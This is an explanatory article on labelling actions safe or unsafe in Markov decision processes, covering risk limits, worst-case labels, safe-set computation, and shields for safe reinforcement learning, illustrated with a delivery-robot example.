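# Labelling actions by their worst outcome and ignoring unlikely outcomes in safe Markov decision processes

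## Decision processes, error states and safety labels

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decisions with partly random outcomes. It originated in operations research in the 1950s and is now used in fields including ecology, economics, health care and telecommunications. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. Some situations, such as a helicopter crash or an explosion in a chemical plant, are so bad that the agent should avoid them whatever it might gain on the way. A simple way to determine which actions the agent may take is to label every action in every state "safe" or "unsafe" before it acts, and to restrict it to the safe ones.

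Can an action be labelled by its worst possible outcome, so that a single bad possibility makes it unsafe? And when can an outcome be ignored because it is very unlikely? The second question matters because, in a random world, many actions have a tiny probability of some terrible outcome. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for classical shields, which are components that block an agent's unsafe actions. These shields block any action that could later lead to a bad state, however small the probability, so they may block most of what the agent could do. Heger had already proposed a criterion in 1994 that extends worst-case control by ignoring bad outcomes whose probability is below a chosen value, as Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) describe in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*.

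### The model and a small example

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state, and transition probabilities. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. For each state and action, these probabilities add up to one.

A delivery robot based at a depot, for example, can take the long way round on level ground or a short path along a ledge. On the ledge, it can come back carefully or hurry. Very occasionally it skids, and then it can only brake.

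| State | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | detour | Depot 1 |
| Depot | ledge | Ledge 0.999, Skid 0.001 |
| Ledge | return | Depot 1 |
| Ledge | hurry | Depot 0.99, Skid 0.01 |
| Skid | brake | Broken 0.5, Depot 0.5 |
| Broken | (none) | Broken 1 |

The support of an action is the set of next states it leads to with probability above zero. The support of "ledge" is Ledge and Skid, and the support of "detour" is Depot alone. Support doesn't depend on how large these probabilities are, so "ledge" would have the same support whether it led to Skid four times in ten or once in a billion.

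The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on the past. Whether it holds depends largely on what the state includes. Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of controlling a tank with random inflows, where the level must stay between two bounds. If the state is just the number of the current time step, the model is not an MDP, because an agent that remembers keeping the outlet shut all along knows that the tank is more likely to overflow than the time step alone would suggest. Adding the agent's past actions to the state fixes this.

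A run is a sequence of states and actions, such as Depot, "ledge", Ledge, "return", Depot, and so on. A policy is a rule that determines how the agent acts at every point of every possible run. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) sorts policies by the information they use. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, a finite-memory policy depends on a bounded part of the past, and an infinite-memory policy can depend on all of it. Policies may also choose actions at random. Heck and colleagues allow both memory and randomness, and define a policy as a function from the run so far to a probability distribution over the available actions.

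The robot needs memory even for ordinary plans. For example, "make one trip along the ledge, then take the detour forever" is not a memoryless policy, because the robot must remember whether it has visited Depot before in order to choose "ledge" on the first visit and "detour" on all later ones.

### Error states, risk and the risk limit

An error state is a state that the agent must not enter. Geibel and Wysotzki treat reaching one as the end of the run, after which the agent has no control. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, adopt this definition and add that the run ends with damage or injury to the agent or to anything else. The robot's only error state is Broken, which it never leaves, and this is equivalent to ending the run.

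Whoever builds the model decides which states count as errors. In the experiments in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), the error states include the holes in a frozen lake and, for an aircraft taxiing along a runway's centreline, any position more than 0.8 metres off the line.

Most MDPs also have rewards, numbers that the agent tries to accumulate, and a designer could try to represent error states as very large penalties. Geibel and Wysotzki object to this for two reasons. In a chemical plant, where the reward is the yield, it seems wrong to measure an explosion that could kill people on the same scale. With a penalty, the designer also doesn't know how likely the resulting policy is to reach an error state.

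They define that probability directly. The risk of a state s under a policy π is the probability that a run which starts in s and follows π ever reaches an error state:

ρ^π(s) = P(some s_i is an error state | s_0 = s)

The risk of an error state is 1 by definition. In small examples, one can find the risk of any other state by listing the runs from it that reach an error state and adding up their probabilities. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its transitions and, if the policy chooses randomly, of the policy's choices.

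Suppose the robot makes one ledge trip with "return" and takes the detour from then on. It can break only by going from Depot straight to Skid and then to Broken, so the risk is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. If the robot takes "hurry" on the way back instead, it can also break by going through Ledge and then Skid, with probability 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.004995. This raises the total risk to 0.005495, about eleven times as high.

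These figures are for a single trip. If the robot takes the ledge forever, each trip multiplies its chance of still being intact by at most 0.9995, so that chance tends to zero and the risk is 1. The risk is also 1 for any memoryless policy that takes "ledge" at Depot with positive probability, because it will keep taking the ledge until the robot breaks. From Depot, the risk of a memoryless policy is therefore 0 if it never takes the ledge and 1 otherwise, and any risk in between requires memory.

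A risk limit, written ν, is the highest risk that a safety requirement allows for a whole run. With ν = 0, the agent has to rule out error states. With ν = 0.001, the careful ledge trip is acceptable but the hurried one is not. Once the robot is at Skid, no policy can meet a limit below 0.5, because the robot breaks with at least that probability.

### Safe states, safe actions and safe policies

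Authors apply the word "safe" to states, actions and policies, and these uses are easy to confuse. The definition for each also varies between authors.

The most obvious meaning of "safe" for a state is that nothing has gone wrong yet. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) use the word this way in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, and point out that a state can be safe now and still lead to a violation later. In Skid, for example, the robot is intact, but no policy can rule out that it breaks. A trap state is a non-error state, like Skid, from which no policy can rule out reaching an error state.

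Trap states are not always easy to recognise. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) built a simplified gas turbine in which too much fuel sets off a humming that can damage the machine. When the fuel is above half its maximum, the humming can grow from one step to the next, and the controller can cut the fuel only a little at a time. Many states therefore have an acceptable current reward even though the controller can no longer prevent damage.

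A state can also be judged safe or unsafe under a particular policy. Hao and colleagues define the feasible set of a policy as the states from which that policy never violates a constraint. Ledge is in the feasible set if the robot takes "return" there and "detour" at Depot, but not if it takes "hurry". Geibel and Wysotzki call a state safe when its risk under the policy is below their limit. Their example is a grid of 36 squares, 11 of them error states, with one of the agent's two goals right beside the error states. The agent slips in a wrong direction with probability 0.21, and the risk limit is 0.13. All 25 of the other squares are safe under the policy with the least risk, but two of them are unsafe under the policy with the highest reward.

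Hans and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a state is safe only if none of its actions can lead to damage or to a trap state. By that standard, no state in which the robot still works is safe. Depot, for example, is unsafe because "ledge" is available there. This seems too strict for a robot that can choose not to take the ledge. A more useful standard is that a state is safe if the right choices are certain to keep the agent out of error states. Depot and Ledge both meet this standard.

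Actions are harder to label because an action's risk depends on what the agent does next, and definitions of a safe action handle this differently. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) considers only the next step and calls an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an error state. Rieder and colleagues assume that the agent takes the safest available actions from then on, and call the action safe if the resulting risk stays within a threshold. In their frozen lake the threshold is 0.075, and a step north from one square is unsafe because runs with a combined probability of 0.08 end in a hole, even with the safest choices afterwards. Heck and colleagues use a relative standard, under which an action is safe if it does not raise the lowest risk the agent can still achieve.

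Applied to the robot, the three definitions agree on "detour" and "return" and on nothing else:

| Action | Cannot lead directly to an error state | Risk at most 0.001 if the safest actions follow | Does not raise the lowest achievable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| detour | safe | safe (0) | safe |
| ledge | safe | safe (0.0005) | unsafe |
| return | safe | safe (0) | safe |
| hurry | safe | unsafe (0.005) | unsafe |
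| brake | unsafe | unsafe (0.5) | safe |

In the last row, "Brake" destroys the robot half the time, but no other action at Skid is better. It is therefore a safe action under the relative standard, even though Skid is a very unsafe state.

Heck and colleagues use the natural definition for policies: a policy is safe if its risk from the starting state is at most ν. Whether a policy is safe does not follow from whether its individual actions are safe. With ν = 0.001, "one careful ledge trip, then detours" is a safe policy, although it contains an action that is unsafe by the relative standard. Going along the ledge forever, always with "return", has a risk of 1, although the actions it chooses at Depot and Ledge both pass the threshold test in the middle column.

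Anisimov and colleagues define a policy as safe if it prefers a safe action in every state where an unsafe one exists. Taken literally, this definition leaves the robot with no safe policy, because Skid has no safe action to prefer. Even a robot that takes the detour forever and never comes near Skid would fail. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) places its requirement directly on policies, without labelling states or actions. The agent may use only policies that preserve, with a controlled probability, its ability to return to where it has been. Imposing this requirement exactly is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method for it is known.

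### What learning adds

So far the transition probabilities have been known, but in reinforcement learning they usually are not. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the field as the study of agents that learn how to behave by trial and error, and here an error can be what the agent must avoid. Hans and colleagues note that the usual ways of exploring are unsafe because they all pick some actions at random, and a random action may be fatal. García and Fernández add that an agent which explores at random, with no prior knowledge of the task, has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad.

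Rare outcomes make this worse. A robot that has taken "ledge" a thousand times still has a 37 per cent chance of never having seen it lead to Skid, in which case it would have recorded Ledge as the action's only outcome.

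## Labelling an action by its worst possible outcome

Under the worst-case rule, an action takes the worst label among the states in its support. One unsafe state there makes the action unsafe, however improbable that state is. An error state is itself unsafe, and any other state takes the label of its best action. States take the best label and actions the worst because the agent can choose its action but not the outcome, which depends on chance.

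With U = 1 for unsafe and U = 0 for safe, the rule is:

U(s, a) = max U(s′), over all s′ in the support of a in s

U(s) = 1 if s is an error state, and otherwise min U(s, a), over all actions a available in s

Neither equation contains a probability. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) applies them to planning problems whose models list the possible outcomes of each action without giving probabilities. It borrows from the theory of two-player games, treating chance as an opponent who picks every outcome and wins if the agent ever enters an error state. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses the same rule for an agent that learns from a damage signal. Under this rule, an action is unsafe if it has any chance of causing damage immediately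 or of leading to a state in which every action is unsafe.

### Why looking one step ahead fails

The equations are circular because the label of an action depends on the labels of the next states, which depend on the labels of their own actions. One way to avoid this circularity is to count only error states as unsafe and look one step ahead, as Anisimov and colleagues do when they define an unsafe action. But this check labels "ledge" as safe, so a robot that relies on it can end up in the trap state Skid, where checking actions no longer helps.

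Looking two steps ahead would be enough for the robot, but not for every model. If the robot slid through ten more states after Skid before it broke, even a ten-step check would label "ledge" as safe. Castellano and colleagues define the lag of a model as the longest an agent may have to wait before the damage from an unsafe action shows. Since the lag differs between models, no fixed number of steps works for all of them.

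### Computing the safe set

In a finite MDP, one can find the labels by elimination:

1. Start with the set of all states that are not error states.
2. Remove every state in which no action keeps its whole support inside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

The remaining states form the safe set. For the robot, the starting set is Depot, Ledge and Skid. The first round removes Skid, because "brake" can lead to Broken. In the second round, "ledge" and "hurry" are ruled out because both can lead outside the set, to Skid. But Depot still has "detour" and Ledge still has "return", so both states stay and the procedure ends.

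The safe actions are therefore "detour" and "return", and the other three are unsafe. The state Ledge is safe because the robot can get back to Depot from there for certain, but the action "ledge" is unsafe because the robot might skid on the way to Ledge. A robot that starts at Depot and takes only safe actions never reaches Ledge.

One removal can cause others. If the detour had even a one-in-a-billion chance of a skid, the second round would remove Depot and the third would remove Ledge, leaving the safe set empty. Every round except the last removes at least one state, so the procedure always ends.

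Every state that remains is safe, because it has an action that is certain to keep the agent inside the set, so the agent can stay there forever. In a state removed in the first round, every action can lead directly to an error state. In a state removed in the second, every action can lead to an error state or to a state removed in the first, and so on. So if p is the smallest transition probability above zero, a state removed in round k has a risk of at least p^k under every policy, including policies with memory or random choices. The state is therefore unsafe, although this lower bound can be extremely small.

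With a risk limit of zero and worst-case labels, a policy that starts in the safe set has zero risk exactly when it takes only safe actions in the states it can reach. Safe actions never lead out of the set, and any chance of taking an unsafe one brings some chance of reaching an error state or a trap state. So a policy can't be unsafe when each of its actions passes the test, as it could earlier. The labels also exclude no choice that is compatible with zero risk, and the agent can choose among safe actions for reward, at random or in any other way.

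The procedure must start with all non-error states labelled safe, because the equations have more than one solution. For the robot, labelling everything unsafe also satisfies them. Depot would be unsafe because "detour" leads only to Depot, which is labelled unsafe, and "ledge" is also unsafe. Applying the equations repeatedly to these labels would never change them. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, prove that repeated application converges to the correct solution if every value starts at zero, which here means safe.

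*Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes all the solutions to the equations for processes without randomness. Except for the solution that labels everything unsafe, each one labels as safe a set of states in which the agent can stay forever and which it cannot enter from outside. Such a set can still leave out states that are safe. For example, if two depots each have a detour and no road connects them, labelling the first safe and the second unsafe satisfies every equation, although the robot would be equally safe at both.

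### Impossible failures and failures with probability zero

A designer could state the strictest safety requirement as "no possible run enters an error state", which theorists call sure safety, or as "the risk is zero", which they call almost-sure safety. A run is possible if every transition and every policy choice in it has a probability above zero.

Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* why the two requirements coincide. A run that fails does so after a finite number of steps, and the probability of those steps is a product of positive numbers, so it is positive too. One possible failing run therefore makes the risk positive, as the run from Depot through Skid to Broken does with its probability of 0.0005. When the aim is zero risk, treating chance as an opponent thus gives the same answer, and only the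 supports matter. Chatterjee and colleagues estimate that computing the safe set takes time proportional to at most the square of the number of states times the number of actions.

The argument relies on each outcome having positive probability. With continuous noise, such as a gust of wind whose strength can be any real number, every exact outcome can have probability zero, so the two requirements can differ.

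They also differ when the agent must eventually reach something. If Broken were the goal, the robot that takes the ledge forever, always with "return", would reach it almost surely (with probability 1) but not surely, because in one possible run it goes back and forth between Depot and Ledge forever and never skids. Any finite stretch of that run has positive probability, but the probability shrinks towards zero as the stretch gets longer, so the infinite run has probability zero.

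Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pack of cards with one card missing. The player may look at a random card and shuffle it back in, as often as they like, before naming the missing one. A player who waits until the other 51 have all turned up wins with probability 1, although one of them might never turn up.

Worst-case labels are therefore too strict for goals of this kind. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) contains a procedure for finding the states from which an agent can surely reach a goal. It starts from the goal and adds a state once some action there can lead only to states already added. Suppose a robot is at a door that opens on half of its pushes. The procedure would never add the robot's state, because a push can leave the robot where it was. But in practice the robot would nearly always get through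 within a few tries.

Planners usually avoid this problem by assuming fairness, which means that if the agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often, each of the action's outcomes occurs infinitely often. Finding the states from which an agent reaches a goal with probability 1 also takes a more complicated computation than avoiding error states. *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2022) expresses it as one repeated computation nested inside another, while avoiding error states needs only one repeated computation.

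Schmalz and Jain show that one can still turn an avoidance problem into a goal problem. They add an artificial goal as an extra possible outcome of every action outside the error states, and make the error states inescapable. Under fairness, a policy is then certain to reach the artificial goal exactly when it can never reach an error state.

### The graded scheme of Hans and colleagues

Two labels don't distinguish a state in which the agent can safely take any action from one in which a single wrong action could be disastrous. Hans and colleagues use four grades, defined in terms of transitions. A transition is fatal if its reward is below a safety threshold τ. In the table, "can" means "with probability above zero".

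| Grade | An action has this grade if | A state has this grade if |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | it can produce a fatal transition | (not used for states) |
| Supercritical | it can lead to a supercritical state | no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never occurs |
| Critical | it is neither fatal nor supercritical, but can lead to a critical state | it is not supercritical, but has at least one fatal or supercritical action |
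| Safe | it has none of the grades above | it is neither critical nor supercritical |

A policy is safe if it takes only safe actions in safe states, and if from every critical state it reaches a safe state in a finite number of steps without a fatal transition. Hans and colleagues call a problem safely explorable only if such a policy exists and the agent starts in a safe state.

If entering an error state counts as fatal, the supercritical states are the trap states and the error states. The critical and safe states make up the safe set. The scheme adds a division of the safe set according to how much a mistake would matter. After any action in a safe state, the agent still has a way to avoid damage, but after an action in a critical state it may not. This distinction is useful to an exploring agent, which doesn't yet know which of its actions are mistakes.

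For an agent that has wandered into unfamiliar territory, Hans and colleagues add a backup policy that should lead it back. One way to learn this policy is to solve an altered form of the Bellman equation, the standard equation for finding policies with the highest expected total reward:

Q_min(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q_min(s′, a′) ]

R(s, a, s′) is the reward for the transition, and s′ ranges over the support of a in s. Q_min is the lowest reward the agent could receive from s onward if it takes a now and makes the best choices later. This is the worst-case rule with numbers instead of labels. To recover the labels, we call an action fatal or supercritical if its Q_min is below τ.

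The altered equation also has multiple solutions. Suppose the robot gets −10 when it breaks and 0 otherwise. Then "ledge", "hurry" and "brake" all have a value of −10. For "detour", the equation reduces to x = min(0, max(x, −10)), and every number from −10 to 0 satisfies it. The correct value is the highest, 0. Hans and colleagues mention only that dynamic programming can find a "non-trivial" solution.

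Later work removed the ambiguity with a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, credit the idea to Fisac and colleagues (2019). In their version, each state has a safety margin g(s), which is negative in error states. Leaving out a term for hostile disturbances, the equation for a given policy is:

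Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), expected value of Q at the next state }

This equation has exactly one solution. In their 2024 paper, Castellano and colleagues object that discounting makes the values less accurate, and that an approximately safe set is not necessarily safe. Another problem is that, for a random process, the equation averages over chance outcomes. If the robot has a margin of 1 while it is intact and −1 once it has broken, and it takes the detour at Depot, then the expected value after "brake" is 0, so "brake" has the value 1 − γ. This is above zero, so "brake" counts as safe, although it destroys the robot half the time. Rao and colleagues do assume the worst about disturbances, so getting a worst-case label would require modelling the outcome of braking as a disturbance rather than as chance.

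#### The gas turbine

The turbine simulation of Hans and colleagues shows how far ahead the trouble can lie. The controller can raise the fuel f by 0.05, lower it by 0.05 or keep it as it is. The new humming is the larger of 2fh and f/5, where f is the new fuel level and h the old humming. The reward is 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)², calculated from the new values, and the threshold τ is −1. Here is what happens to a turbine at fuel 0.95 and humming 2 if the controller cuts the fuel at every step:

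| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.95 | 2.00 | 3.48 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 3.60 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 6.12 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 9.79 | −1.15 |

The third transition is fatal. Keeping or raising the fuel would only have made the humming grow faster, so the turbine was already in a supercritical state at the start, when its reward was still high.

Hans and colleagues ran two main experiments. In one, the backup policy was a fixed rule that raised the fuel at levels up to 0.4 and lowered it otherwise. In the other, the agent learnt a backup policy from 324 transitions recorded by a teacher. Before trying an action, the agent estimated the lowest reward it would receive from taking the action and then following the backup policy. This estimate is more cautious than Q_min, because a better policy might avoid a low reward that the backup policy would not.

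In both experiments, the agent explored large parts of the state space without a fatal transition. The learnt backup policy was the weaker of the two, so the agent rejected some harmless actions and explored less when using it. A neural-network method trained on either data set still matched the optimal average reward of 1.166, and dynamic programming reached 1.164 on one and 1.132 on the other.

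This is good evidence that the method copes with delayed damage, but it doesn't show how the method handles unlikely outcomes. The simulated turbine is deterministic, so each action can lead to only one state and there are never several outcomes from which to pick the worst.

#### Why the robot has no safe state

As noted earlier, the robot has no safe state by this standard, because of actions that it could simply leave alone. The exact grades are:

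| State or action | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "brake" | fatal | it can break the robot |
| Skid | supercritical | "brake" is the only action there |
| "ledge", "hurry" | supercritical | both can lead to Skid |
| Depot | critical | "ledge" is available there |
| Ledge | critical | "hurry" is available there |
| "detour", "return" | critical | both lead to Depot |

There is no safe policy either, since a safe policy must lead from critical states to safe ones. The robot therefore meets neither requirement for safe exploration, although its risk is zero if it takes the detour forever.

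If the designer deleted "ledge" and "hurry" from the model, Depot and Ledge would become safe, even though the robot could do nothing it couldn't do before. The safe set would not change. So the scheme suits an agent that might try anything. The worst-case labels are more useful for an agent that can avoid known unsafe actions or has a shield that blocks them.

### Deciding whether one state is safe

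Elimination by hand works for four states, but planning models usually describe a state by the values of many variables, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Often, though, one only needs to know whether a particular state is safe.

Jain and colleagues need this to test learned policies. When a policy ends up in an error state, they look for the action that caused the failure. They call an action a fault if the policy took it in a safe state and it can lead to an unsafe one. If a car accelerates towards a wall, the fault is the acceleration, not a turn it made 27 steps earlier. To find faults, they work backwards through the failed run and determine whether each state was safe. Their algorithm, TarjanSafe, found at least one fault in 86 per cent of the test cases, and in almost all of those there was only one.

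TarjanSafe searches for a policy that never meets an error state by trying actions and following every possible outcome. It can stop when the outcomes lead back to states it is already examining, because cycling forever through safe states counts as success. Schmalz and Jain show that it can be extremely slow. They construct a chain of d layers with two states in each, where every step can lead to either state of the next layer and the last layer leads back to the start. There are no error states, but TarjanSafe cannot confirm that any state is safe until it has returned to the start, so it goes through the same states again along each of the 2^d paths. A chain with 30 layers has 62 states and more than a billion paths.

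They compare it with two other algorithms. Prop-U works backwards from the error states. It marks an action as unsafe if the action can lead to a state already marked, and a state as unsafe once all its actions are marked. For the robot, it would start from Broken and mark "brake", then Skid, then "ledge" and "hurry", and then stop. Prop-U gives the same labels as elimination without rechecking every state in every round.

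The other algorithm, iPI, starts with a preferred action for each state and tries to prove that the resulting policy is safe. When it finds a state in which every action is unsafe, it marks that state, switches to other actions where necessary, and tries again. Each failed attempt marks at least one new state, so the number of attempts cannot exceed the number of states. If the robot's preferred action at Depot is "detour", iPI needs to examine only Depot.

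In the table, n is the number of states, m is the number of actions counted over all states, and b is the largest number of outcomes of any action. The size of a policy is the number of states it can reach.

| Algorithm | Best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Prop-U | number of error states | proportional to b × m |
| TarjanSafe | size of the smallest safe policy | exponential in m |
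| iPI | size of the smallest safe policy | at most proportional to b × m × n |

Schmalz and Jain state that TarjanSafe's worst case is at least 2^m. Their chain has 2d + 2 actions and 2^d paths, so it supports a bound closer to 2^(m/2), which is still exponential.

Prop-U has the best worst case, but in the tests it ran out of memory while it was still listing the error states. The models had up to 80 integer variables with values up to 70. A compact representation of sets of states didn't help, because it became too large after a few backward steps. iPI solved almost every problem within a second.

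iPI and TarjanSafe were about equally fast on the problems from the earlier work, which included stacking blocks and driving a truck along a line. In a new test based on the game Flappy Bird, a bird has to fly round a course forever without hitting an obstacle. For safe states in this test, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially faster than iPI's. For unsafe states, the two were again about equally fast, since either could find the danger without following every path.

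iPI is fast because it leaves most of the model unexamined. When it succeeds, it has found one safe policy from one starting state, but it may provide no information about the other actions available along the way. Checking whether one of those actions is also safe requires running iPI again from each state in that action's support.

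## Shields that block every action labelled unsafe

An agent that learns by trial and error may try any action, so one safe policy is not enough to protect it. Every action in every state it may reach needs a label, and a shield enforces those labels. The shield's designers compute the labels before learning starts, and the shield then blocks or replaces any action labelled unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to build shields for requirements that can depend on the past as well as on the current state.

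### From a requirement to an automaton

The main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second in either case. The agent controls the valve and must learn to save energy without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

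A list of forbidden water levels can't express the condition on the valve, because it concerns the past. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore write requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In this language, G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". With steps of one second, the condition on opening the valve is:

G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

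This formula requires that if the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it stays open for the two steps after that. A second formula applies the same rule to closing, and G(level > 0) and G(level < 100) require the water level to always stay above 0 and below 100.

The method works for any safety property, which is a requirement whose violations always show after a finite number of steps. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes. "The drone must eventually reach its target" is not a safety property, because the drone might still arrive however long it has been flying.

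An algorithm can turn any formula of this kind into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads the run step by step and enters an error state as soon as the run violates the requirement. Besides the error state, the tank's automaton has six states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been so for one second, two, or at least three. Alechina and Logan note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields* that an automaton's size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

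The shield treats the automaton's state as part of the state of the world. A requirement about the past then becomes an ordinary error state to avoid, and the worst-case rule applies as before. But the water level alone no longer determines which actions are safe. Here is what the agent may do at 97 litres, if the level has to stay between 1 and 99:

| Valve so far | Actions that respect the three-second rule | Safe actions at 97 litres |
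|---|---|---|
| Closed for 1 or 2 seconds | close | close |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | open, close | close |
| Open for 1 second | open | none |
| Open for 2 seconds | open | open |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | open, close | open, close |

If the valve has been open for one second, it has to stay open for two more, and the level could reach 101 litres, so this is a trap state. If the valve has been open for three seconds, the same level is harmless, because the agent can close the valve now or after another second, when the level will be 99 litres or less.

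The shield keeps the agent out of the trap state by blocking actions that could lead to it. It stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also stops the agent from closing an open valve when the level is below 4 litres, because the level could fall by 3 litres before the agent may open the valve again.

### The abstraction and the game

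To plan ahead, the shield needs a model of what can happen. Alshiekh and colleagues use an abstraction, a simplified model that need not contain probabilities or anything else irrelevant to safety. It must be conservative, meaning that it includes every run that can really happen, though it may also include runs that can't. For the tank, the abstraction divides the water level into 100 bands of one litre, lists the bands that can follow each action, and leaves out energy consumption. Könighofer and colleagues report that shields can now handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

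The next step combines the automaton and the abstraction into a two-player game. In each round, the agent chooses an action and its opponent, the environment, chooses any change in the water level that the abstraction allows. The opponent wins if the automaton ever enters its error state. The states from which the agent can always prevent this form the winning region, which is the safe set of the combined model. The elimination procedure already described finds this region. In each state, the shield permits the actions that keep the run inside the winning region whatever the opponent does.

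The tank's game has 602 states. Of these, 600 are combinations of six automaton states and 100 water levels, and one more represents all violations of the requirement. The last is a "paradise" state, which the game enters if the environment does something the abstraction rules out. The agent wins automatically from there.

Alechina and Logan call this choice debatable. Alshiekh and colleagues defend it, arguing that a shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. If impossible events counted as losses instead, the opponent could win at once by making one happen, and no state would be safe. But every action in the paradise state keeps the agent in the winning region, so the shield permits every action as soon as it observes something its designers thought impossible.

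### Before or after the learner

A shield can come before the learner or after it. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action, then passes it on to the environment if it is safe and replaces it if it is not.

Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts a restricted list of actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that several widely used algorithms have versions that do, and that a pre-shield can be hard to integrate without one. A post-shield works with almost any agent, including one that has stopped learning, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

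The difficulty with post-shields is what the agent should learn from an action that the shield has replaced. Suppose the agent chooses "open" at 97 litres and the shield keeps the valve closed. The reward that follows is the result of "close". Alshiekh and colleagues suggest two ways of updating the agent's estimate for "open":

- It can receive a punishment. The agent then learns that "open" is unsafe here without the tank ever overflowing, although its final policy may still contain some unsafe actions.
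- It can receive the reward for "close". The agent then has no reason to avoid "open", since choosing it has the same effect as choosing "close".

Either way, the shield has to stay in place after learning. The agent can also give the shield a ranking of several actions, and the shield then selects the highest-ranked safe one, which interferes less with the agent's preferences.

A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. For this to hold, the shield must choose replacement actions by a fixed rule, and in general the agent must see the shield's state. Otherwise "open" would sometimes work at a given water level and sometimes not, for no reason the agent could observe.

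### Correctness and minimum interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields guarantee correctness and minimum interference. Correctness means that no run violates the requirement and the agent always has at least one permitted action. Minimum interference means that the shield blocks an action only when it must.

The proof of correctness is by induction on the steps of the run. The run starts in the winning region, where every state has a permitted action and no permitted action can lead outside, so the run never leaves. During the run, the shield only has to check the next action, because the computation of the region already accounts for all later steps.

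This works because risks of zero always add up to zero, whereas small nonzero risks accumulate, as they did for the robot that kept taking the ledge. Heck and colleagues prove that the two guarantees conflict once the risk limit is above zero.

Minimum interference is harder to prove, because a blocked action might have turned out well. If the tank holds 3.5 litres and the agent tries to close the valve, the outflow could be zero for the next three seconds. The proof therefore uses a second environment, in which everything the abstraction allows has a positive probability. There, a blocked action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. Both environments fit the abstraction and everything observed so far, so the shield can't distinguish them. Any shield that is correct for every such environment has to block the action.

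The shield therefore interferes as little as possible only relative to its abstraction. If at least half a litre flowed out every second, the agent could safely open the valve at 94 litres, because the volume would rise by at most 4.5 litres in three seconds. A shield whose abstraction allows zero outflow would still block this action.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, defines a minimal shield more exactly. A shield interferes with an agent in a given situation if it blocks an action that the agent might have taken there. A correct shield is minimal if, for every agent, every other correct shield interferes in at least the same situations. The shield that permits exactly the actions that stay in the winning region is minimal. A shield that permitted an action leaving the region would not be correct, because some agent would take that action and the opponent could then force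 a violation. A minimal shield therefore never interferes with an agent that already meets the requirement under every possible outcome.

This definition replaces an earlier one, under which a shield should allow any run that turns out to avoid the error states. One such run is a single trip along the ledge in which the delivery robot does not skid. But the shield has to decide whether to allow the trip before the robot sets off, when the robot could still skid.

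For requirements that are not safety properties, a minimal shield may not exist. Cano Córdoba's example is "take action a at least once". If the agent keeps choosing b, a correct shield must eventually step in. But whenever it does, some agent would have chosen action a on its own at the next step.

### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on small simulated tasks. The Pac-Man task appears in the version they published in 2018, and the other results are from the longer 2017 version.

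| Task | What the shield had to prevent | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid | crashes, and more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | no negative rewards, and faster learning |
| Robot in a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | crashes | 0.6 seconds | best path found only with a ranking of three actions and no punishment |
| Car driving round a block | hitting a wall | 2 seconds | no crashes, while the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
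| Water tank | overflow, running dry, switching the valve too soon | under 1 second | best policy reached much sooner than without a shield |
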